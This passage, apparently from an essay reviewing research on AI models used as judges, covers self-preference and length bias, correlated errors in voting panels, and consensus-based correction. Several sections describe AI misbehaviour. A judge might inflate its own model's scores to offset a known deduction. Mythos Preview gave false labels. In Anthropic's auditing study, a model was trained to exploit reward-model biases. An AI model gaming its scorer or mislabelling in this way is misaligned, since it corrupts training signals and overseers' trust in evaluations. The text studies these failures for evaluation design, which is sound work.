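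When the two orders gave different verdicts, the study counted a tie. This stops a judge that chooses by position from favouring either answer, but it also discards any preference based on the text. Judges gave their own model family 6.7 percentage points of extra support across all pairs, and 21.1 points on the pairs where the order made no difference. Those pairs may be unusual in other ways, so 21.1 isn't a corrected estimate, but swapping the order can clearly make another bias look smaller than it is.

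Adjusting scores for length suits a judge that rewards padding. If the judge instead values thoroughness, the developer would do better to state in the rubric which details matter for the task.

Removing authorship labels prevents a judge from reacting to a name, but the judge can still react to the style of the text. Removing the labels may not even reduce self-preference. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Koo and colleagues that large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the real names, while smaller models favoured theirs more.

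Developers can also do harm by correcting a bias they have measured badly. A simple measure of family bias compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. Using this measure, *Who Judges Matters* found a bias of 16.0 points in Qwen judges and −0.4 in Yi judges. But the measure also picks up differences in answer quality, and Qwen models wrote the strongest answers while Yi models wrote the weakest. When the study instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, it found a bias of 7.6 points in both. A developer who relied on the simple measure would deduct more than twice the right amount from Qwen and leave Yi's advantage in place.

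### Judges that respond to the correction

Suppose a judge scores its own model 0.6 points too high, and the developer subtracts 0.6 points from each of those scores. If the bias is a fixed error, the scores are now fair. But if the judge wants its own model to win and learns about the deduction, it can add 1.2 points instead, and the model will still score 0.6 points too high.

The developer can test for this by telling the judge about the deduction in half of the runs, chosen at random. If the judge gives its own model the same lead in both halves, the deduction is probably safe. If the lead is larger in the runs that mention the deduction, the developer should repeat the test with a deduction from an unrelated model's scores. A judge that raises those scores just as much may only be trying to undo what it sees as an unfair penalty.

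In the mislabelling study, the stricter rubric seems to have led Mythos Preview to refuse rather than give false labels. A developer who counted only false labels would think the new rubric had nearly solved the problem. It makes sense to record refusals as well, and to send the refused cases to a person or to a judge from another company.

Mythos Preview also gave false labels less often when the prompt left out the consequences, but it still gave some. A judge may have other reasons for a wrong label, or it may guess what the labels are for.

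### Why panels fail when judges share errors

Developers often ask several judges and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer was the reference label.

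Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated ($\bar\phi = 0$) and as one if they always err together ($\bar\phi = 1$). The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel, however large, could count as more than about 2.6.

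As a smaller example of the effect on a vote, suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. In the right-hand column below, all three share a single verdict 39% of the time and vote independently otherwise, so the correlation between their errors is 0.39.

| | Independent judges | Correlated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 3 | 1.7 |
| Majority is wrong | 10.4% | 14.1% |
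| All three agree | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 11.7% |

The correlated panel is still better than one judge, but its agreement is misleading. The judges agree more often than independent judges would, and they are wrong far more often when they agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

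The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer would need reference labels to know which judge was best, but using labels to give the more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points on the first dataset.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. The errors of two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found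 that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

The judges may share some of these errors because they all use a broader definition of "contradiction" than the people who labeled the items. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Adding more votes would not change this, but a clearer definition in the prompt might.

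Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same items. This comparison favours people, because their own most common answer is correct by definition, while all nine models can be wrong about an item.

Voting can also make a bias worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each judge independently picks the longer one 70% of the time. A majority of three judges picks it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 90% of the time. Voting cancels the random errors that sometimes favoured the short answer but leaves the bias the judges share. When Kohli had the same nine models compare pairs of answers, every one of them preferred the answer in slot A, even with a warning against position bias in the prompt. Swapping the order of the answers can remove this bias before the vote, but a shared preference for long answers would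 remain.

A panel does help when its judges' biases point in different directions. If Qwen judges favour Qwen's answers and Yi judges favour Yi's, the two preferences can offset each other on a panel that includes both. *Who Judges Matters* found that outcomes differed on 18.5% of comparisons between a balanced panel of four model families and panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two models being compared. It recommends that the family of a model being compared should not dominate the panel, and that researchers report how results change with the choice of judges.

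### Correcting judges towards the consensus

In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues use the panel's average to correct each judge. They had ten models answer 500 requests and judge one another's answers, then converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A small neural network learned to adjust the ratings so that the judges agreed more closely. One of its inputs was how similar each answer was to the judge's own.

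On a separate set of 100 requests, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average given by the other judges before the correction, and from 15% below to 4% above after it. The network was trained to bring the ratings into closer agreement, so the narrower range alone is little evidence of greater accuracy. The average correlation between the judges' ratings and human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence.

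The correction can't remove an error that most judges share. Suppose three judges overrate a wordy model by 60, 40 and 20 rating points. Moving all three ratings to their average leaves each one 40 points too high, so the total error is still 120. If the errors were +60, −40 and −20, the average would be right. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method might reinforce a preference for wordiness if most judges shared it.

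### Systems that learn to exploit a judge

A judge with no goals can still do harm, because the chatbot being trained adapts to the judge's errors. Suppose a judge gives 0.1 points too many for every extra 100 words. The developer tests it on answers that differ by about 50 words, so the bias adds only 0.05 points and nobody notices it. The chatbot then learns that 2,000 extra words earn 2 points. The judge's rule hasn't changed, but the differences in length are now far larger than those the developer tested.

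This is why a judge can work well for choosing among ordinary answers and badly for training. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, answers that score 1 point above the mean are on average about 0.8 points better in quality, so choosing high-scoring answers is a sensible way to find good ones. But training can produce answers that no ordinary set contains. If padding is easier to learn than good medical advice, most of the later gains in score may come from padding.

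The model may also pick up a judge's blind spot without looking for it, as the model in Yue and Vance's experiment did with the capitals of former states.

An auditing study that Anthropic published in 2025 tested something closer to deliberate exploitation. The researchers invented a list of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on documents describing these biases and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited other biases in the documents that it had never been trained to exploit.

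A model that had only learned separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would have had no reason to do this. The model's behaviour makes more sense if it was trying to get high scores from reward models and used what it had read about how to get them. The researchers set out to create such a model, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It does show that a model can acquire the goal of pleasing a scorer even if the scorer has no goals.

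Shared errors make exploitation harder to catch. Suppose a developer uses Kohli's nine judges and asks people to settle every item on which the judges disagree, much as the proposal with two opposed models sends disagreements to a person. If people always gave the reference label, accuracy would rise from 72.0% to 97.1%, though they would have to check 681 of the 1,000 items. The judges would agree on all 29 remaining errors, so nobody would check them, and a model trained on these verdicts would be rewarded for those errors.

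The remedy is to also check some unanimous verdicts. If 9.1% of them are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 99% chance of including at least one error. The developer needs to draw new samples during training, because the model's answers change and may expose errors in the judge that earlier answers didn't.

### Does this rescue the objection?

Exploitation brings back part of the regress objection, which was that a judge's values need aligning. A judge that only makes errors has no values to align, but its developer can't measure those errors once and stop, as the owner of the bathroom scale can, because training keeps producing answers that the earlier measurements didn't cover.

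The checking has to be repeated, but each round can end with a person who looks at some answers and decides whether the judge was right. No other model has to check that decision. So where people can recognise a good answer and keep checking, using a judge without goals avoids an endless series of models checking models.

The objection is much stronger when people can't tell whether an answer is good, as with a long research plan or a program too large to review. Some of Barnett's critics make the related argument that a model can match people's answers to ordinary moral questions and still fail to identify outcomes that are safe for a powerful system to pursue. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement. That is fair if the question is how well a judge does on typical cases. But training a system to get high scores will push it toward cases where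 the judge is wrong, so the judge's worst errors matter more than its average accuracy.

Replacing the model with a human judge wouldn't remove this problem. Students who take many exams graded by the same examiner learn what she likes, and some learn that instead of the subject.
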